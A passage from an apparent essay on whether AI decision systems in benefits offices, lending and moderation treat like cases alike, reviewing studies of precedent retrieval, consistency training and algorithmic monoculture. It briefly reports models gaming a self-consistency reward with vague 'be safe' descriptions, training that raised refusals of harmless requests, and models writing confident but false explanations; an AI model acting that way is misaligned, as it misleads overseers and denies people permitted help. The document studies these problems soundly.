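"Accuracy" here means matching what the moderators or the group had decided, which is different from consistency. If a moderator removed one joke and kept another just like it, no consistent method could match both decisions. To save work, Chen and Zhang also left out the reasons for past decisions. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each past case as relevant or not, and the final decision depended only on those labels and the recorded outcomes. Suppose moderators removed a comment about a game because it contained an advertisement. The record shows only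 that they removed it, so GPT-4 Turbo might count it as a precedent for removing a harmless comment about the same game.

### When the recorded outcome takes over

A benefits office would probably take the simpler approach of keeping its written rule and showing the model a few similar past decisions with each new claim. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* tested this approach on requests for refunds, repairs and other benefits under paraphrased versions of nine real companies' and agencies' policies. The researchers chose requests that were close calls.

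In one case, a guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after about ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences. With no past cases to look at, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three near-copies of the request to the record, all with weaker claims, including one in which the guests had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running. DeepSeek never approved the new request when these three were marked as refused, and always approved it when they were marked as approved.

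The researchers repeated this with 65 requests and seven models. The first column of figures shows how many percentage points the approval rate rose when they changed the three recorded outcomes from refused to approved. For the second, they removed the outcomes and compared the effect of showing three stronger claims with that of showing three weaker ones:

| Model | Outcomes changed to approved | Stronger claims instead of weaker |
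|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (could be chance) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (could be chance) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (could be chance) | −19.0 |

The recorded outcomes made four of the seven models more likely to decide the same way. They had no clear average effect on the largest Claude and GPT models, but shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. With a second set of near-copies, which changed only the disputed facts, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

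Even without the outcomes of past cases, every model approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones. Ten minutes of hot water, for example, seems like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no running water. The models may have identified what the new request lacked, or they may have applied a higher standard after seeing strong claims. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

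Instructions helped only partly in DeepSeek, the one model that received them. When the researchers warned that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria, the effect of the recorded outcomes fell from 39 points to 21.8. Directly ordering the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

Mistakes in the record can also spread to new decisions. The researchers built a store of 780 cases and used a keyword search to find the three most similar to each request. When they reversed every outcome in the store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. Opus and Sol showed no clear shift, but correct records didn't help them. On requests that human annotators had also judged, seeing similar cases with the correct outcomes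 lowered Opus's agreement with the annotators by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4.

The researchers wrote these cases and chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the effects may be smaller with an office's real records, where many claims are clear. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes was only 6.3 points, which could be chance. But a search is supposed to find similar past cases, and an office most needs help with borderline claims.

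### Following a reason or copying an outcome

It isn't always a mistake for a past outcome to affect a new decision. A fortiori consistency requires an office to approve a claim if it approved a weaker one, and to refuse it if it refused a stronger one. The near-copies were roughly weaker or stronger in this sense, so DeepSeek's decisions can be compared with what precedent would require:

| Past cases shown | What precedent requires | Approval rate | Approval rate without the outcomes |
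|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker claims, approved | approve | 76.7% | 58.5% |
| Weaker claims, refused | nothing | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| Stronger claims, approved | nothing | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| Stronger claims, refused | refuse | 6.4% | 34.6% |

Respect for precedent could explain the changes in the first and last rows, although under the written policies those recorded outcomes were mistakes. It can't explain why refusing the weaker claims lowered the approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%. Guests who leave the tap running should lose their claims, but that is no reason to refuse a guest whose water tank was too small. DeepSeek seems to have copied the refusals, though it may have inferred that the company was generally strict.

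A system can follow a precedent by checking whether the reason for the earlier result also applies to the new case, or it can copy the earlier outcome because the two cases look alike. Both methods usually give the same answer, so an overseer needs test cases designed to distinguish them. Suppose the record includes a claimant whose long delay the office excused because of a hospital stay. The overseer writes one file that repeats this claimant's story almost word for word but replaces the hospital stay with a holiday, and another about someone with a different job and a different illness who was also in hospital. A system that follows the reason should excuse only the second claimant, while one that copies outcomes is more likely to excuse the first.

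The seven models saw past cases without any reasons attached, so the experiment doesn't show how models would use those reasons. It is somewhat encouraging that GPT-4 Turbo followed its own explanations perfectly when Limpijankit and colleagues showed them to it, but a model that reliably follows the reasons in its record will also follow the bad ones.

### Rewarding the same answer

A developer can also train a model to be consistent. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used questions that people had asked online about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with the reward

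R = αH + βF

where α and β are weights that add up to 1. H is the entropy of the answer's text, which measures how varied its symbols are and stands in for how informative it is. F is higher when the answers to the male and female versions have similar entropy.

After training, the average gap between the two versions fell from 0.06 to zero for job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investment questions. But neither gap was statistically significant before training. When Prabhune and colleagues tested 51 questions individually, three had significant gaps before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three each time, so this is weak evidence that the training made a difference.

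Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two people got the same advice. It depends only on how often each symbol appears, so shuffling the words of a letter wouldn't change it, and a letter excusing a claimant can have the same entropy as one refusing her.

The benefits office would need a different reward. The system should score higher when it reaches the same decision and cites the same factors after only the wording changes, and lower when it gives the same answer after an important fact changes. The complaints about financial companies that Priest used would suit this training because he varied both their writing style and their facts.

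### Combining principles with cases

Caputo argues that rules and cases depend on each other. A rule against vehicles in the park is hard to apply without examples of what counts as a vehicle. A decided case contains far more detail than anyone needs, so people need a rule to tell which details matter.

He would therefore give AI systems a few higher principles for resolving conflicts among the others, and clarify each principle with approved examples from difficult cases. Members of the public would choose principles, decide sample cases written by a language model, and explain their decisions. If people who started from different principles agreed about a case, their answer could guide later decisions.

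The evidence from Buyl and colleagues supports the idea of ranking principles, since annotators and models often ranked them differently when they had to supply their own rankings. Chen and Zhang's results suggest that cases can convey standards that written guidelines leave out, though they compared cases with guidelines rather than combining the two.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* comes closer to testing the combination, and its results are discouraging. Similar cases distorted the models' decisions even though the models also had written criteria. Those cases had no reasons attached, whereas Caputo's proposal would record people's reasons along with their decisions. That difference may matter, but nobody has shown that adding reasons solves the problem, and Caputo himself says his proposals need experiments.

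He also wants a definition of which cases are alike to emerge as a model generates variations, without experts supplying it. This seems unwise if seeing a strong claim makes a model less willing to approve a slightly weaker one. It would be safer to draw the definition from the workshops that Feng and colleagues held, or from the list of factors in the office's own rule.

The benefits office could avoid much of the trouble by consulting past decisions only after the model has drafted a new one. The model would decide each claim under the written rule without seeing earlier cases. Software would then compare the draft letter with past decisions, and a caseworker would settle any conflict. Past decisions would still constrain new ones, but the model would have no recorded outcomes to copy. The checking would take staff time, which the office could reduce by rewriting any part of the rule that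 kept causing conflicts.

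## When should consistency give way?

A caseworker who compares a draft refusal with earlier letters may conclude that the mistake is in one of the earlier letters. Suppose the office now thinks that a hospital stay alone should not have excused the claimant in Case A. Under the standard, the office must still excuse the next claimant with a hospital stay and the same record, and so repeat the mistake.

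### Repeating a mistake

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States often follow earlier decisions that they think were wrong. Fairness is a weak justification for this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the first litigant won a case she should have lost, her luck is no reason to repeat the error. If she lost a case she should have won, repeating the error would wrong a second person. Fairness does support following the earlier decision when the law left the result open, though Marmor is less sure. For example, some legal systems let a person who innocently buys stolen goods keep them, while others return them to the owner. Either rule may be acceptable, so a court that has chosen one has a reason to apply it to everybody.

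Predictability is a better justification for following precedent. Judges disagree and make mistakes, so people can forecast decisions more reliably if courts follow earlier decisions, including mistaken ones. According to the encyclopedia, this supports following some wrong decisions, but perhaps fewer than many courts now follow, because a predictable rule can still be a bad one.

A court that judges a precedent wrong can sometimes limit the damage by overruling it, which ends its binding force. A lower court can't overrule a higher one. Most appeal courts can overrule their own decisions, but they usually require more than an ordinary error, for instance that the decision was "plainly" wrong. A court can also decline to extend a bad precedent to similar cases. The common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century more and more people found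 this rule objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. Likewise, a benefits office with doubts about Case A could keep excusing people who had been in hospital but refuse to extend the reason to the parent at the bedside in Case C.

In a benefits office, a supervisor, not the system, should have the power to overrule a letter. She could reasonably use it more freely than a court does, because few claimants see the letters and so few rely on them. But if she could overrule a letter just because she would have decided differently, the letters would commit the office to very little. She should have to record what the mistake was and which ranking replaces it.

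She must also decide what happens to old cases. When a court overrules a precedent, the change normally applies to past events too, but a litigant who won under the old rule usually keeps what she won. One who lost may have to hope for new legislation, a pardon or a voluntary payment. The office can do better because it can search its files in minutes. If it decides that a hospital stay should outweigh an earlier late claim, it can find everybody it refused under the opposite rule and reopen their claims. If it decides the reverse, it should probably leave the people it excused alone, since many will have spent the money.

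A model update can contradict hundreds of earlier letters without anyone having decided that it should. Before switching, the office should run the new version several times on old files and compare the results. Suppose the outcome changes in 300 of 10,000 files. Some of these changes will be noise and some will correct mistakes, but others may reverse a ranking that claimants have already seen in letters. A supervisor should approve or block each reversal before the new version goes live.

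The office should describe in its public notice how the change will affect claims. "From 1 March, a hospital stay will outweigh a written warning" helps a claimant work out whether she is affected, while "We have upgraded our system" does not. The notice is more helpful if it also explains why the office changed its mind and who can ask for a new decision. The Federal Communications Commission did something similar when it openly disowned its old rulings on swearing.

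### Whose file came first

Even without mistakes, early cases set priorities for later ones, so the order in which files arrive can determine who wins. Take three of the office's claimants, all of whom had a hospital stay and an earlier late claim. The claimant in Case A also had a short delay, and the claimant in Case D also had a written warning. Suppose the system decides whichever of Cases A and B comes first just as it did in its original letter, and then has to stay consistent under the reason model:

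| | If Case A comes first | If Case B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | excused "because of the hospital stay" | the office may excuse her, but only if the letter cites the short delay |
| Case B | the office must excuse him | refused "because of the earlier late claim" |
| Case D | the office may refuse her, but only if the letter cites the written warning | the office must refuse her |

Both sequences are consistent, so an overseer who checked only for contradictions would pass either one. But whether the claimant in Case B wins depends on which file the server opened first.

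Lawyers call this path dependence. Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that precedent creates it in several ways, for example because each decision makes a similar one more likely. She concludes that courts should consider relaxing precedent where they expect it to be especially harmful. *The Path Dependence of the Law* (2009) adds that precedent makes it harder for courts to adjust to new conditions and may even discourage them from noticing them. If hospitals start treating more patients at home, for instance, "hospital stay" will gradually stop identifying the people who were too ill to file, but a system that keeps relying on it will still look consistent.

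Lindquist and Cross, in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, found that American judges were freer to follow their ideological preferences where no precedents existed, but also that precedent mattered less once a large number had accumulated. This may be because a judge with hundreds of precedents can find one for either side. Software that compares each draft with every old letter would have the opposite effect, since each new letter can only add constraints.

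However, an office can avoid much of the problem because, unlike a court, it can draft decisions on hundreds of cases before any of them binds it. It could have the system draft decisions on the first 500 claims, run the consistency check on them in 20 random orders, and list the claims whose outcome depends on the order. A supervisor would then choose the rankings that settle those claims before any letters went out. This would delay the first decisions by perhaps a few weeks.

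### The same refusal everywhere

A consistent system can also do harm because so many organisations use it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer or lender generally doesn't wrong the person it turns away. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is serving his own interests badly, but he owes applicants no duty to serve them well. (He may owe them something if he promised to use other criteria, and he may not discriminate by race or sex.)

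They apply the same reasoning to the maxim about like cases. If it means that a decision-maker should apply its rule consistently, they think algorithms generally do so already. If it means that the rule should recognise everyone who is alike for its purpose, they think a rule that fails to do so is merely a worse tool. The first claim seems too optimistic about language models, which often decide the same file differently on different days.

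Creel and Hellman think the moral position changes when many employers or lenders use the same algorithm. Someone it misjudges can't simply apply elsewhere, because it will misjudge her there too. Losing access to most jobs or loans is a serious harm, and whoever causes it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule provides no justification, and even the fact that a rule is good for business may not be a strong enough one.

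The same exclusion can occur when firms use different products. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that systems built on the same pre-trained models or data tend to exclude the same people.

Creel and Hellman want to break up this uniformity, partly by adding randomness. Suppose two equally accurate models each wrongly reject one of ten qualified job applicants, the first rejecting Alice and the second Juan. If every firm picks one of these models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan both have a chance of being selected by some firm.

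In the most thorough reply, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, whether or not firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left at the next. With three candidates and two firms that hire one person each, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share a ranking. If they rank separately, she ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one third. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and fix.

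This reply is weaker when the number of places isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a threshold, people would be more likely to get a job when firms used different algorithms, because there would be more jobs. They don't think hiring works like that, but lending often does, and a benefits office can excuse everyone who qualifies.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular sound borrower is

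0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If they share one system, it is 1 in 10. But variety helps bad risks too. If each lender wrongly accepts 10% of unsound borrowers, an unsound borrower who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting a loan from at least one, compared with 10% if they share a system. Whether variety is better therefore depends on which mistake does more harm.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, which is that several different algorithms can together bring more information to a decision than one can. In a model they describe, two firms each prefer a more accurate shared algorithm to their own, but they would hire better candidates on average if each used its own. The loss may be modest, though. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its own model of hiring, a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall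 welfare.

The standard for rationales requires each lender to apply its own reasons consistently, not to agree with other lenders, so a regulator can enforce it while encouraging lenders to use different systems. Randomising within one office is harder to reconcile with the standard, but still possible if the office discloses it in the letter. "Our two methods disagreed about your claim, so we drew lots" is a reason the office can apply to everyone in the same position.

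Claimants usually can't turn to another benefits office, so a system that consistently misjudges someone may keep doing so for years. The best protection is an appeal to a person who applies the written rule and doesn't have to follow the system's earlier reasons.

### Reasons that commit to nothing

A system can avoid contradicting itself by saying less. If every letter read "after considering all the circumstances", no two would conflict. Agencies already have a reason to write this way, since the Food and Drug Administration's vague guidance helped it in court against the e-cigarette companies. Most of the statements from online platforms that Brandes examined had no text explaining why a post broke the rule.

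Models seem to drift the same way when developers train them to match their explanations. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked a model how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, separately gave it such requests, and rewarded it when its description fitted its response. In a simple version of this training, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may have been accurate by a model's own idea of safety, but nobody could use it to predict which requests the model would refuse.

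Pres and colleagues avoided this partly by requiring each description to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also had a panel of AI judges with conflicting ethical views score the fit, because such judges tend to disagree about how to apply a vague rule. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 36% of the test requests that its description implied it would refuse. Training it to give better descriptions raised this to 92%, and it still answered nearly all the requests that its description implied it would answer.

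They could also train the behaviour to fit the description. This cut the share of harmful requests that got past the model from 15% to 0.5%, but also raised refusals of ordinary harmless requests from about 1% to 10%. If an office trained its system to match its letters, the system might similarly refuse more good claims.

The fixes need test cases that should be refused and test cases that should not. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that a vague description of its behavior could score as well as a precise one. The models were small and described general policies, so the results are only suggestive about letters on individual claims, although the incentive is the same.

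Rewarding detail can also go wrong. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, which were confident but often false. An overseer can't count on looking inside the model instead. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than when it read only the conversation.

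An overseer should therefore measure how much the letters commit the office to, as well as how often they conflict. The measures of generality and precision from Limpijankit and colleagues suggest a way to do this. An explanation counts as informative about a new case only if it narrows down what an observer should expect. Suppose an overseer writes 1,000 test files. At first the office's letters let her predict 800 of the decisions, and 40 of those predictions are wrong. After the developer starts penalising contradictions, the letters let her predict only 100, of which one is wrong. If she looked only at the error rate, she would see it fall from 5% to 1% and miss that the letters had become much less useful.

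Keeping the overseer's test out of training would also help, so that the developer fixes the causes of conflicts without rewarding the model for passing. The system should be able to write that a case was close without being penalized, since a penalty would encourage it to invent a decisive factor or use vague wording.

### Where the standard fits

The standard suits decisions where someone with power over others applies a known rule to many similar cases. Benefits decisions are the clearest example. The rule lists what matters, claimants can't go elsewhere, and the office can reopen a wrong refusal. Lending decisions fit nearly as well, but lenders need to change their criteria when the economy changes. An overseer should therefore mainly compare decisions made under the same version of the policy.

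In sentencing, the consistency standard should apply to the reasons but allow some difference in the sentences. Marmor's two robbers, for example, received 10 and 12 years, and both sentences were proportionate.

Content moderation has published rules and millions of similar cases, which makes contradictions easy to find. But people who want to break the rules study the explanations, and a precise reason for removing one post may show them how to word the next. So a platform may need to overrule its own reasons within days of giving them, and to share some details only with its auditor.

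The consistency standard fits badly when people want answers tailored to them. If two people ask whether to leave their jobs, a good adviser may stress savings to one and unhappiness to the other, for reasons that depend on the whole conversation and that no list of factors would capture. A tutor may praise a discouraged student's weak essay and criticise a confident student's better one. A novelist who asks for five endings wants them to differ, and it isn't unfair if another novelist gets a sadder one. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency can discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words, and much good advice and writing depends on such strategies.

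A mistake in these settings also matters less to third parties, and the user can usually ignore the answer or ask again. This isn't true of everything an assistant says. If it gives one user a maximum safe dose of a painkiller, it should give the same figure to the next user of the same age, weight and health, even if it phrases the advice differently.
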